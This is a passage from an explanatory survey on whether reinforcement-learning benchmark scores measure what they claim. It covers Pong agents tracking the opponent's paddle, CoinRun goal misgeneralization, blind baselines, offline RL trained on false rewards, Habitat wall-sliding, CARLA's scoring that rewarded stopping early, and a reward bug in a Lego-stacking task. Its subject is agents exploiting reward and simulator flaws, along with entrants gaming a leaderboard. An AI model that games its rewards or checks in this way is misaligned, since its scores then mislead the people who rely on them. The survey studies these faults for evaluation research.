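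This is a good defense of the score, but it does little to support many of the conclusions people draw from it. The 2015 paper that introduced DQN, which Blüml and colleagues quote, said that agents must "generalize past experience to new situations". That could mean only new screens within the same game. But anyone who hears that an agent far outplays humans at Pong will assume that it tracks the ball, and would expect it to cope with a lazier opponent.

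The defense is also weaker for comparisons between methods, which Bellemare and colleagues designed the ALE to support. In ordinary Pong, IMPALA scored 9, while DQN, PPO, MDQN and i-DQN scored between 18 and 20. When the opponent stood still, IMPALA scored 6, while those four methods and C51 scored between −13 and −18. IMPALA therefore ranked second to last of the six methods in the original game but first in a slightly altered version.

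Blüml and colleagues suggest several features of IMPALA's training as possible reasons it did better, but the cause isn't clear. According to the main text, only IMPALA used a larger, more complex network, but according to the appendix, PPO used a network of the same style. If the appendix is right, the network alone can't explain the difference. Results from one game, with a few trained agents per method, are also weak evidence for ranking methods in general.

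Results on the altered games arguably leave the original scores valid for the original games, but they refute the claim that an agent has learned the skill a person would use to get the same score. Whether that counts as a divergence depends on what the person reporting the score says it shows.

### Procgen's random levels

Procgen's designers wanted to make this kind of claim more reliable by testing agents on levels they had never seen. Such a test shows when an agent has memorized routes, but it can miss a shortcut that is present in every generated level.

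In CoinRun, the player starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach the coin at the right end. An agent that runs to the right and ignores the coin gets the full score on every new level.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether agents learn to go for the coin in CoinRun. They trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, ten times the largest number Cobbe and colleagues had needed to prevent overfitting in any game. The only reward was 10 points for collecting the coin, which ended the episode. The researchers then tested the agents on levels with the coin at a random reachable location.

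The agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, though they still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies competently. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

### How often the agent gets the coin anyway

An agent that ignores the coin still runs into it quite often, since the coin may lie in its path. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often an agent would touch the coin's position if the coin were invisible, and used that as a baseline.

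*CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports a similar experiment. Its standard agent, also trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, collected the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels. The baseline was 55.50 percent, so seeing the coin added at most 3.63 percentage points. The paper suggests that this small lead may come from avoiding monsters and lava, and it describes an agent that kept moving right, past the coin.

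The size of the score drop is a poor measure of how strongly an agent relies on a shortcut. If the coin had usually landed on the agent's path, the score would barely have fallen, even though the agent would have been following the same rule.

Langosco and colleagues also varied the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin. When the coin was moved in just 2 percent of levels, or about 2,000 out of 100,000, agents missed the coin and ran to the end far less often. Larger shares helped more. This suggests that the agents were able to learn about the coin all along, but the standard levels did not require them to.

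### To the right, or to the wall?

Agents might behave this way because they learned to run to the right, or because they are heading for the tall wall that is always next to the coin at the end of training levels. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it passed straight through and kept going, which supports the "run to the right" explanation.

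PPO trains a critic alongside the policy to estimate how much reward the agent can expect from its current position. In the same training run, the critic learned a different shortcut from the policy. Its estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall, and across 950 images, the presence of a coin did not discernibly change them.

Langosco and colleagues also made heat maps of the critic's estimates. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, but the researchers say the maps alone can't rule out that the coin matters somewhat. They also had trouble telling whether a highlighted object raised or lowered the estimate. For example, circular saws, which kill the player, sometimes appeared to raise it. Hilton and colleagues had reported the same difficulty in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), which examined the inside of a CoinRun agent. As with Pong, changing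 the game gave more convincing evidence.

### Competent at the wrong goal, or just lost?

A low score on altered levels can mean that the agent pursues the wrong goal or that it no longer knows how to act at all. Langosco and colleagues propose a formal way to tell the two apart. Take the path τ that an agent follows, and compare two explanations of it. Under the first, the agent is trying to reach some goal, which could be any square in a grid. Under the second, it is a "device" that reacts to what is in front of it by a fixed rule. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if its reward is low in the new setting and, on average,

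$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) > p_{\text{device}}(\tau)$$

so that goal-seeking explains its path better than fixed reactions do.

They calculated both probabilities for scripted paths in a 20 by 20 grid. Under this method, a path that led straight to the goal's old location was almost certainly goal-directed, while a path that wandered at random because the starting point had moved had only about a 7 percent probability of being so. Both paths would earn a low score, so the score alone couldn't have distinguished them.

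Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation becomes impractical in larger environments, and for CoinRun they instead watched where the agents went. Nobody has applied a test of this kind to the altered Atari games. It would be useful to know whether the Freeway agents that never crossed the road were pursuing a different goal or none at all.

### Mazes, keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues repeated the experiment with Procgen's Maze game, in which a mouse looks for cheese. They trained an agent on random mazes with the cheese always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese in random places, the mouse went to the corner anyway. The original game places the cheese at random, so this experiment shows what an agent can learn from a flawed level generator, but it doesn't show that ordinary Maze scores are misleading.

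In a second version, the mouse trained to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time in 102 trials, leaving out those where the red line lay on the only route to the gem. It had learned to look for color more than shape. It's hard to call this a mistake, because the training never indicated which of the two mattered, and a person might well have chosen the gem too.

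In the third task, adapted from a Procgen game called Heist, the agent collects keys and uses them to open chests. Only opening a chest earns a reward, and each chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before it opened the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, which was displayed in the corner of the screen.

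This case differs from CoinRun because collecting keys was never a perfect substitute for opening chests, even in training. It was a useful step toward the reward and happened more often than the reward itself. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to pick up substitutes that are easier to learn or more frequent than the real goal. Many games have intermediate steps like this, so designers can't rule out the problem just by checking for cues that always accompany success.

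### How to weaken a shortcut

More varied training is the best-supported remedy, though how much variety is needed depends on the task. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) reproduced the CoinRun result, then placed the coin at random within the rightmost 20 percent of each training level. The resulting agent could find coins anywhere in a level, including places where none had appeared in training.

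Varying the goal's position during training helped less in the maze than in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and enlarged that region in steps. Agents found randomly placed cheese more often as the region grew, but they kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large. This surprised the researchers, since location was by then an unreliable guide even in training. Two tasks are too few to explain the difference. One possibility is that the coin in CoinRun is easy to run into, so the agent is soon rewarded before it reaches the end, whereas a mouse in a maze has to choose the right branch first.

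*CoinRun* uses a method called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). The ACE agent first trains on the standard levels, with the coin at the right-hand end. It then continues to learn on levels with the coin elsewhere, but receives no information about rewards there. The paper reports that this agent generalized to the correct goal. The method would be useful when a designer can easily produce unusual levels but can't score them. The designer still has to supply levels in which the coin isn't at the right-hand end.

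Most of these remedies require someone to first identify a cue the agent might be relying on. Removing the opponent from the Pong agent's inputs works only after someone has discovered that the agent relies on it, and moving the coin in CoinRun works only if someone suspects that its position matters. CoinRun's designers could easily have randomized the coin's position. The cue in Pong was much less obvious. By 2024 the game had been a standard test for about a decade, and according to Delfosse and colleagues, nobody had previously reported that agents were relying on the opponent's paddle.

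## How well can an agent score without the ability being tested?

Researchers had to suspect that Pong agents rely on the opponent's paddle before they could show it. Another check doesn't require guessing what agents rely on. A researcher could delete the ball from the screen, train a new agent from scratch and see how well it plays. If it still won most games, a high Pong score would be weak evidence that an agent tracks the ball.

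A blind baseline is a policy that lacks the information or ability the benchmark is supposed to test, such as sight, memory or even the correct reward. Researchers have to train it without that ability rather than remove the ability afterwards. An agent that loses a sense after training may fail because it had learned to depend on it, even if there was another way to win.

### A worked example

Suppose random play scores 0 on some benchmark, a blind baseline scores 70 and the full agent scores 80. The share of the full agent's score that can be credited to the ability is

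$$\frac{\text{full} - \text{blind}}{\text{full} - \text{random}} = \frac{80 - 70}{80 - 0} = 12.5\%$$

An agent without the ability can also earn the other 70 points, so they are not evidence of the ability. The full agent may still have used the ability to earn all 80 points, but we can't determine this from the score alone.

The baseline also changes how methods compare. A second method that scores 78 is only 2.5 percent below the first in raw score, but 20 percent below it in points above the baseline (8 instead of 10). If scores vary by 3 points from one training run to the next, a few runs of each method will not show which is better at the ability being tested.

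### Linear policies and random search

In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) trained policies for the MuJoCo robots without deep neural networks, which researchers have often credited for RL's success on these robots. Their simplest policy is linear, so each motor's torque is a weighted sum of the robot's observations plus a constant, with random noise added during training.

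In five of six Gym tasks, the linear policy achieved 79 to 94 percent of the published neural network scores. In the sixth, Swimmer, it scored 362, compared with the network's 131. A slightly richer policy, which first passes the observations through fixed random sine functions, did better than the linear one in most tasks and scored 6,477 in HalfCheetah, compared with the network's 4,800. The comparison with the networks isn't perfectly controlled, because their scores came from OpenAI's website and they were trained with a different algorithm.

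An agent that stands still in Humanoid earns about 5,000 points. The linear policy scored 5,873, about 91 percent of the network's 6,482, but it earned only about 59 percent as many points above 5,000 as the network did.

*Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* simplified the training as well. The policy is a matrix M that turns observations into torques. The program picks a random change δ, runs the robot once with the change added to M and once with it subtracted, and compares the returns. After trying many such changes, it keeps the b most promising and updates the matrix:

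$$M \leftarrow M + \frac{\alpha}{b\,\sigma} \sum_{k=1}^{b} \left[ r(M + \nu\delta_k) - r(M - \nu\delta_k) \right] \delta_k$$

Here r is the return, ν sets the size of the changes, α sets the size of the update, and σ is the standard deviation of the returns. Random search reached more than 11,500 in Humanoid, the highest return reported at the time. It also outscored SAC in Hopper (3,306 against about 3,000) and Walker2d (4,205 against about 3,500). In HalfCheetah, however, it scored 5,024 against SAC's roughly 11,500.

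The paper took SAC's scores from another paper's graphs and chose the settings for random search using the same three random seeds whose results it reports. Random search did worse in a further test with 100 new seeds, succeeding about 70 percent of the time in most tasks but only 20 percent in Walker2d.

Linear policies respond to the robot's state, so they aren't blind. Their scores are evidence that these tasks don't need deep networks, but the robots still do the intended task, which is to move forward. Rajeswaran and colleagues also found that their policies worked well only in the narrow range of situations they met in training. A walker that started upright walked well, but a small push made it fall and it couldn't get up. When the researchers started some episodes with the walker lying on the ground, the linear policy learned to get up but walked less efficiently than richer policies,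 a difference that the standard task had mostly hidden.

### Walking without feedback

Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, removed the observations too. Each joint follows a wave:

$$q_i(t) = a_i \sin(\theta_i(t) + \varphi_i) + b_i$$

The policy is "open-loop", meaning that the desired position q of joint i depends only on time and not on what happens to the robot. The phase θ advances at one speed in the first half of each cycle and another in the second. An automatic search chooses the two speeds and each joint's amplitude a, phase shift φ and offset b, about a dozen numbers in all.

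The robot still has some feedback, because a standard controller uses the joints' positions and speeds to convert the desired positions into torques. Raffin and colleagues count this controller as part of the environment because many real robots come with one. But the policy receives no information about whether the robot is upright, falling or moving at all.

These are the average returns over ten training runs. The last column gives the oscillators three times the training budget.

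| Task | SAC | Random search | Oscillators | Oscillators, 3× budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,514 | 1,241 | 1,235 | 2,130 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,538 | 2,195 | 2,400 | 4,003 |
| Hopper | 4,039 | 2,538 | 1,241 | 2,056 |
| Swimmer | 240 | 267 | 356 | 357 |
| Walker2d | 3,192 | 444 | 1,508 | 2,500 |

In Swimmer the oscillators beat SAC, so a high score there is no evidence that a policy responds to its surroundings. But in HalfCheetah, which has no upright bonus, SAC scored more than four times as much as the oscillators. About 77 percent of SAC's score there is beyond what the oscillators could reach with the same budget, using the formula above and taking random play as roughly zero.

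In Ant and Hopper, standing still earns about 1,000, so the oscillators' scores of about 1,240 are weak evidence of walking or hopping. Raffin and colleagues describe the oscillators as comparable to PPO, but they list the same PPO score for Hopper and Walker2d, which looks like a copying error.

They then trained both methods in simulation to make a cat-sized four-legged robot run, and tested them on the real robot. SAC averaged 0.81 meters per second in simulation but only 0.04 in reality, because its jerky commands didn't suit the motors. The oscillators averaged 0.55 in simulation and 0.36 in reality, so the method that scored lower in simulation ran faster on the real robot. SAC was trained without the usual techniques for such transfers, such as randomizing the simulated physics, so this was not the best RL could do. The oscillators, however, can't react to a push or recover from a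 fall.

### Guessing the weights

Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020), in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, tested agents that did no learning. They gave small neural networks random weights and recorded each network's scores over 20 episodes. They tested 10,000 networks of each of six designs on Gym's five "classic control" tasks.

In CartPole, a policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The maximum score is 200, and an average of 195 counts as solving the task. Of the simplest networks, which have just eight weights, more than 3 percent solved it. If each guess succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N guesses is

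$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

With p at 0.03, 100 guesses have about a 95 percent chance of producing a solution, and the average wait is about 33 guesses.

The other tasks were harder to solve by guessing. In the continuous version of Mountain Car, where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the best network averaged 96.1, above the threshold of 90. In the ordinary version, the best average was −120.2, short of the −110 needed, although Oller and colleagues list this task among those that simple networks can solve. In Pendulum, the best network averaged −635, below the threshold of −140.

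A network that averages 195 on CartPole does balance the pole, so the score is good evidence of that agent's ability. But the task is so easy that guessing would also have worked, which makes the score poor evidence that the training method is good at learning. CartPole is still useful for checking that a program runs properly.

### Learning from the wrong rewards

In offline RL, an agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings. These include the reward at each step, and a good final score is supposed to show that the method can use those rewards to find a better policy. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) tested this by replacing every reward with zero, with a random number between 0 and 1, or with the true reward multiplied by −1. They then scored the trained agents using the true reward.

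Researchers in one study trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms. On several datasets from D4RL, a popular offline benchmark, agents trained on false rewards did much better than the policies that had produced the data. In a few cases they beat agents trained on the true rewards.

The explanation has two parts. Offline methods are usually pessimistic: they assume that anything absent from the recordings is bad, because they have no way to check. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic method approximately solves

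$$\max_\pi J_{\tilde r}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to } \pi \text{ staying within the recorded states and actions}$$

where J is expected return and r̃ is whatever reward the agent receives, true or false. If every policy that stays within the recordings also happens to be good, the reward hardly matters.

The second part of the explanation is in the recordings. A Hopper recording stops when the robot falls, so the longest recordings tend to show the best hopping. An agent that tries to stay in situations like the recorded ones for as long as possible will avoid falling, and in some of these datasets the recorded way to avoid falling is to hop forward. Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct. Before training on false rewards, they strengthened it somewhat by deleting the final step of recordings that ended in a fall, so that the data no longer showed the fall itself.

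The HalfCheetah results support this explanation. All HalfCheetah recordings last 1,000 steps, so their length is unrelated to their quality. Agents trained on them with false rewards mostly did no better than agents that imitated the data. The exceptions were recordings made by an expert, where imitation is enough for a high score. False rewards also hurt more when a dataset mixed recordings from many policies, because an agent could stay within the data in many ways, not all of them good.

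The result also depends on the algorithm. Two provably pessimistic methods, ATAC and PSPI, performed well with false rewards. CQL, a popular alternative, failed almost completely on the Walker2d datasets.

Li and colleagues turn the test into a measure of how much a dataset favors good behavior regardless of reward:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{J^*}{\max\left(J^* - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}}, J_{\text{negated}}),\; 0\right)}$$

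Here J* is an estimate of the best possible return, and the other three are the returns after training on each kind of false reward. If the best return is 100 and the worst of the three is 80, the bias is 100/20, or 5. If the worst is 0, the bias is 1. With ATAC, the expert datasets for Hopper and Walker2d had infinite bias, because even the worst false reward led to a return at least as high as the estimated best. A high score on those datasets is no evidence that a method uses rewards.

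### StarCraft by the clock

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) is a set of 14 battles from the strategy game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit and sees only what is near it, and the team has to defeat an army run by the game's built-in AI. Researchers used SMAC to test whether agents can cooperate when each has only partial information.

Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, suspected that agents in SMAC hardly needed to observe the battle. The same units start in the same places every time, so if nothing else about a battle is random, memorized moves may be enough, as they were for the Brute in Atari. To test this, they trained policies that received only the time step and the unit's identity. The training algorithms, MAPPO and QMIX, had access to the full state of the battle during training, but the finished policies did not.

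Ellis and colleagues name four scenarios in which MAPPO policies without observations did as well as normal ones, including 3s5z, where the team has three stalkers and five zealots. In others, such as 27 marines against 30, they did clearly worse than normal policies but still won often. There were only four scenarios in which neither algorithm found a good policy without observations. One was "corridor", where six zealots must hold a narrow passage against 24 zerglings.

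A blind baseline can also fail because of how it was trained. In the scenario 2c_vs_64zg, the blind MAPPO agents learned nothing, which would have suggested that agents need observations, but the blind QMIX agents did well. A low baseline score is therefore weaker evidence than a high one, since a different algorithm might have succeeded.

SMACv2, the replacement that Ellis and colleagues built, randomizes the units and their starting positions in every episode. It also gives each unit type its proper sight and attack ranges, with a minimum attack range. The policy that received only the time step failed on every SMACv2 map, including maps where normal agents often won.

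Random starts force agents to use what they observe, but not to rely on each other. If every unit can see the relevant enemies, no unit needs information that only a teammate has. Ellis and colleagues therefore added an optional rule under which only the first unit to spot an enemy is guaranteed to see it afterwards. At the strictest setting, no other unit can see that enemy, and the agents struggled to reach even modest win rates. When all units could see it, the agents came close to solving some of the maps.

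### Memory and cooperation

Recent work applies the same idea to memory. *Memory, Benchmark & Robots* (2025) introduces a set of robot tasks and compares a network without memory to one with memory to check that the tasks need it. *DolphinBench* (2026), a memory benchmark for agents, has a design rule that no test should be passable without memory. Such comparisons need care because networks with different kinds of memory can also differ in other ways. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025) compared seven designs and concluded that return is a confounded measure of memory.

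In the broadest audit, *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026), Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues trained agents with and without memory, ten times each, on 37 cooperative multi-agent scenarios, using MAPPO and a related algorithm, IPPO. Memory gave a statistically significant gain in 16 scenarios (43 percent).

| Suite | Type of task | Scenarios where memory helped |
|---|---|---|
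| MPE | Simple moving and signaling | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX, original maps | StarCraft-style battles | 9 of 9 |
| SMAX, SMACv2-style maps | Battles with random teams and starts | 3 of 3 |
| MaBrax | Several agents control one robot's body | 1 of 5 |
| Hanabi | Card game with hidden cards | 0 of 1 |
| Overcooked V1 | Cooking together, everything visible | 0 of 5 |
| Overcooked V2 | Cooking together, some information hidden | 0 of 11 |

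The 43 percent depends heavily on the mix of scenarios, since the two Overcooked suites account for 16 of the 21 scenarios without a significant gain. Agents in Overcooked V1 can see everything, so there is no reason to expect memory to help them, and without that suite the figure rises to 50 percent. The lack of a significant gain also doesn't prove that memory is useless, especially with ten runs.

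Hanabi is the most surprising entry because players can't see their own cards and have to infer them from their teammates' hints. Memory may still help there if a method can use it better than MAPPO and IPPO do. In an earlier experiment by the same group, the agents' observations also included the whole discard pile, so they didn't have to remember it.

The SMAX results seem to conflict with those of Ellis and colleagues, because SMAX reimplements SMAC's battles and memory helped in all nine of the original maps. The different baselines may explain this. The SMAX baseline had no memory, whereas the policy without observations still knew the time step, which an agent can use memory to track. Differences between the two versions of the game may also matter.

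Tessera and colleagues also found that the agents' actions depended on the past, beyond what the current observation could explain, in all 37 scenarios. The agents were therefore using their memory even in the 21 scenarios where it brought no significant gain. A blind baseline can show that an ability is unnecessary for a high score, but not how the full agent gets its score.

Researchers have to experiment on the full agent to answer this question. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025), in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, did so with a small game in which four agents each choose an action and try to predict what the others will choose. Agents with memory and observations averaged 9.97, close to the maximum. Agents with neither averaged 9.23, because they had settled on fixed patterns of actions during training and could easily predict each other.

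The researchers then replaced two of the four agents with partners that followed their own patterns. The blind agents' score fell to 4.62, and the score of the agents with memory and observations fell to 4.80. So the latter had also been relying on a shared habit, even though they could observe their partners. The researchers then trained new agents with the same networks alongside the unfamiliar partners, whose patterns started at a random point in each episode. The game now required agents to predict their partners, which the agents with memory learned to do and the blind ones did not.

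## What faults were found in navigation, driving and robot-arm benchmarks?

Navigation, driving and robot-arm benchmarks simulate jobs that people want real machines to do, so researchers can sometimes compare a benchmark score with how well a real machine does the job. Atari games and MuJoCo robots, by contrast, mostly stand in for harder problems that researchers care about more.

### Sliding along walls in Habitat

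Habitat is a simulator in which a virtual robot moves through 3D scans of real buildings. In one standard task, the agent knows the direction and distance to a goal and must stop within 0.2 meters of it. Researchers report the success rate and a stricter measure, success weighted by path length (SPL):

$$\text{SPL} = \text{average over episodes of } \; S \times \min\left(1, \frac{d}{\ell}\right)$$

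Here S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, d is the length of the shortest path to the goal, and ℓ is the length of the path the agent took. An agent that always arrives but travels 25 percent farther than necessary scores 0.8.

In *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019), Kadian, Truong and colleagues tested whether these scores predict how well a real robot does. They arranged cardboard obstacles in a laboratory room in three ways, scanned each arrangement and loaded the scans into Habitat. They then ran nine trained agents on the same routes in simulation and in the real room, where the agents controlled a small wheeled robot called LoCoBot. The agents shared a network design but differed in their sensors and training settings. Each agent drove five routes three times in each arrangement, for 405 runs in simulation and 405 in reality. The real runs took about 40 hours.

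Kadian and colleagues first used the simulator settings of the 2019 Habitat Challenge, a public competition, with small changes to match the robot. Nearly every agent succeeded almost every time in simulation, but success rates on the robot varied widely. The correlation between success rates in simulation and on the robot was only 0.18.

The main reason found for the gap between performance in Habitat and on a real LoCoBot was the way the simulator handled collisions. The simulated robot slid along a wall when it drove into one, while LoCoBot stops when it touches something. The agents had learned to push into obstacles and slide around them. Habitat also measured each move as a straight line between the start and end positions, so a slide around a corner could count as a shortcut through the wall.

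Kadian and colleagues then tried 22 combinations of simulator settings, with sliding on or off and different amounts of random error in the robot's movements. The best match to reality had sliding off and no random error. The challenge settings had no random error either, so the whole improvement came from one switch:

| Simulation compared with reality | Sliding on | Sliding off |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of success rates | 0.18 | 0.84 |
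| Correlation of SPL | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Pairs of agents in the wrong order by SPL, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |

Sliding therefore changed the ranking of agents as well as their scores. With sliding on, the agent that did best on the robot still came first in simulation, but its SPL was 0.81 and two other agents had 0.80. On the robot, it scored 0.74 and they scored 0.61 and 0.58.

Kadian and colleagues' evidence about validity is unusually direct because they had the same policies do the intended task in the real world, with enough agents to calculate a correlation. Most of the tests in earlier sections altered a game or a simulator and recorded how the score changed. Raffin and colleagues also used a real robot, but they compared only two methods.

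The figures for the corrected simulator are probably somewhat optimistic, because Kadian and colleagues chose the settings using the same nine agents and room. The correlation also depended on the quality of the scans. Removing 5 percent of the triangles in the 3D model lowered the correlation by 23 percent.

The paper says that policies that exploit sliding "fail disastrously in the real world", but its results are less clear. The three agents trained with sliding averaged an SPL of 0.61 on the robot, while the six trained without it averaged 0.55. The six also trained with random movement errors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sliding. The results do suggest that an agent can train with sliding and still navigate a simple real room fairly well, so sliding is more clearly a problem in testing than in training.

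### A later result that depended on sliding

Habitat still allows sliding by default. In *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025) found that most of the published code they checked turned sliding off, but that FGPrompt, a recent method for finding the place shown in a photograph, left it on. With a small network trained by RL alone, FGPrompt had a reported success rate of 92 percent. This was close to the 94 percent of DEBiT, a larger system whose vision network first learns to estimate the relative position of two camera views.

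Monaci and colleagues retrained both designs and several variants, with sliding either on or off in both training and testing:

| Agent | Success with sliding on | Success with sliding off |
|---|---|---|
| DEBiT | 90.5% | 81.7% |
| FGPrompt's design | 83.6% | 31.7% |
| The same without its rearrangement of image patches | 83.2% | 44.6% |
| A version using a vision transformer | 71.1% | 35.3% |

DEBiT led under both conditions, but its lead over FGPrompt's design grew from 7 points to 50. FGPrompt's design also fell from first to last among the three agents without pre-training. The paper doesn't show how much results varied between training runs, so the order of those three agents is less certain than the large drop in all their scores.

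Exploiting the walls does not account for all the points the agents lost. When Monaci and colleagues tested without sliding, the FGPrompt agent trained with sliding succeeded 54.6 percent of the time, compared with 31.7 percent for an agent trained without it. Further training without sliding raised the first agent's success rate to 65.7 percent. Agents that get stuck on walls rarely reach the goal, so they have little chance to learn what it looks like from nearby. Sliding helped the agent learn, much as the moderate upright bonus helped the two-legged walker. On this evidence, the fairest comparison is between the best version of each design in the realistic setting. DEBiT leads that comparison by 16 points, 81.7 percent to 65.7.

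### How CARLA rewarded drivers for stopping

CARLA is a driving simulator with a public leaderboard. In version 2.0, according to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, the score for a route is the share of the route completed times a penalty:

$$\text{driving score} = 100 \times x \times \prod_j p_j^{\,n_j}$$

Here x is the fraction of the route completed, n is the number of infractions of each kind and p is the factor for that kind. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.50, hitting another vehicle by 0.60, hitting a static object by 0.65 and running a red light by 0.70.

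Completion adds to the score steadily, but each infraction removes a share of everything the car has earned so far. Suppose a car hits four static objects, evenly spaced along a route. If it finishes, its score is 0.65⁴, or about 0.18 (18 points out of 100). If it stops after a fraction x, it will have hit about 4x objects, so its score is roughly

$$x \times 0.65^{4x}$$

The score is highest at x = 0.58, where it is about 0.21, so the car scores higher by stopping just past the halfway point than by finishing the route. In general, stopping early raises the score whenever the penalty multiplier for the full route would be below 1/e, or about 0.37. Once the car stops, the simulator ends the route after 180 seconds without any action.

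Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out the same thing for their own entry in the 2024 CARLA challenge. Their car learned by imitating a scripted driver, not by RL, but the scoring formula treats both kinds of agent alike. They estimated that each kilometer multiplied the score by 0.43 on average, on routes of about 10.3 kilometers. The best place to stop was then only 1.18 kilometers from the start:

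$$x = \frac{-1}{10.3 \times \ln 0.43} \approx 0.115$$

They set the car's target speed to zero after 1.5 kilometers. On a set of validation routes, stopping early raised the model's score from 0.96 to 5.10, even though it cut the share of the average route completed from 69 percent to 11 percent. The formula predicts a score of about 4 for stopping there, which is reasonably close to the result.

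Early stopping may have decided the order of the top entries too. Renz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CarLLaVA*, described the system that won the challenge's sensor track with 6.87 points, ahead of Zimmerlin and colleagues' 5.18. It also stopped on purpose, waiting until the steering was nearly straight so that it wouldn't park in an intersection and be hit. Renz and colleagues submitted it with four stopping distances:

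| Stopping distance | Driving score |
|---|---|
| 1,300 m | 3.93 |
| 1,800 m | 4.49 |
| 2,100 m | 6.87 |
| 2,400 m | 6.35 |

With either of the two shorter distances, the winner would have scored less than the runner-up. But the scores were noisy. Three later submissions with the 2,100-meter limit scored 5.5, 6.8 and 5.3, so chance could account for the winning margin and part of the difference between distances. The fault certainly distorted the scores. It could easily have changed the ranking too, but these results don't prove that it did.

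The size of each penalty can also affect the ranking. *DriveMLM* (2023) compared two driving systems, ThinkTwice and InterFuser, on an earlier set of CARLA routes. ThinkTwice had the higher driving score but did worse when the cars had to finish every route and were scored on how often they needed intervention. ThinkTwice often crossed stop lines, for which CARLA's penalty is small.

Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed calculating the penalty from infractions per kilometer, so that stopping early would no longer reduce it. CARLA changed its formula in March 2025, explaining that entrants were looking for the best moment to stop instead of improving their software. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives the new penalty as

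$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j}$$

where c is 0.60 for hitting a static object. The car in the example now scores 0.29 for finishing and about 0.24 for stopping at 58 percent. If infractions come at a steady rate, driving farther always raises the score.

The new formula no longer rewards a bad driver for stopping early, but it gives it very few extra points for finishing. A car that would hit 40 objects on a full route scores 4.0 points if it finishes and 3.8 if it stops halfway. CARLA advises against comparing scores from the two versions because the new formula raises scores overall.

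### The arm that flipped the block

The best-known robot-arm case, the flipped Lego brick, affected published results much less. Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017). A random policy almost never does this, so they added rewards for partial progress. At each step, the agent could earn 0.125 for having its fingers near the brick, 0.25 for grasping it and 1 for having the bricks stacked.

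The program counted the brick as grasped if it was at least 3 centimeters above the table, because the designers assumed that only a brick in the gripper could be that high. But in one version of the reward, they measured the height from the wrong point on the brick, so flipping it over, which raised its bottom face, was enough to earn the grasping reward.

Krakovna and colleagues, whose article made the case famous, later clarified that this reward was a fixed bonus for having the brick's bottom face above 3 centimeters, though retellings often describe it as rising with the face's height. The fixed bonus explains why the agent didn't try to stack the upside-down brick on the other one, which would have been harder and earned no more.

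Popov and colleagues found this problem and two others while designing the reward. In one, the agent gripped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. In the other, it held on to the brick because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

The flip did not change the ranking of methods or the level of the published scores. The final policy stacked the bricks in 95.5 percent of 1,000 trials with random starting positions. A flipping agent's return would have looked low, because the final goal was worth much more than partial progress. A bonus of 0.25 per step adds up to at most 37.5 over a 150-step episode, whereas Popov and colleagues say that agents with returns above 100 reliably stack the bricks.

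### Two reward functions under one name

The maintainers of Meta-World, a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, replaced its reward functions without clearly marking the change. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) calls the old rewards V1 and the new ones V2. In the pick-and-place task, the V1 reward rises to about 1,200 per step, while the V2 reward is at most 10. Meta-World's official score is the share of attempts that succeed, so the change altered the rewards agents learned from and affected scores only indirectly.

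Researchers went on comparing new results with numbers copied from older papers. McLean and colleagues reran three methods for training one agent on many tasks, SM, PaCo and MOORE, ten times each with both sets of rewards. These are the success rates on MT10, a set of ten tasks, beside the figures in the 2024 paper that introduced MOORE:

| Method | Published | Rerun with V1 | Rerun with V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
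| MOORE | 88.7% | 61.4% | 83.2% |
| PaCo | 85.4% | 26.2% | 73.6% |
| SM | 71.8% | 71.4% | 84.9% |

SM's published figure matches its rerun with V1 rewards, while the figures for MOORE and PaCo are much closer to their reruns with V2 rewards. The published comparison, which mixed the two versions, put SM last, 17 points behind MOORE. When all three were rerun with the same rewards, SM came first and PaCo last under either version.

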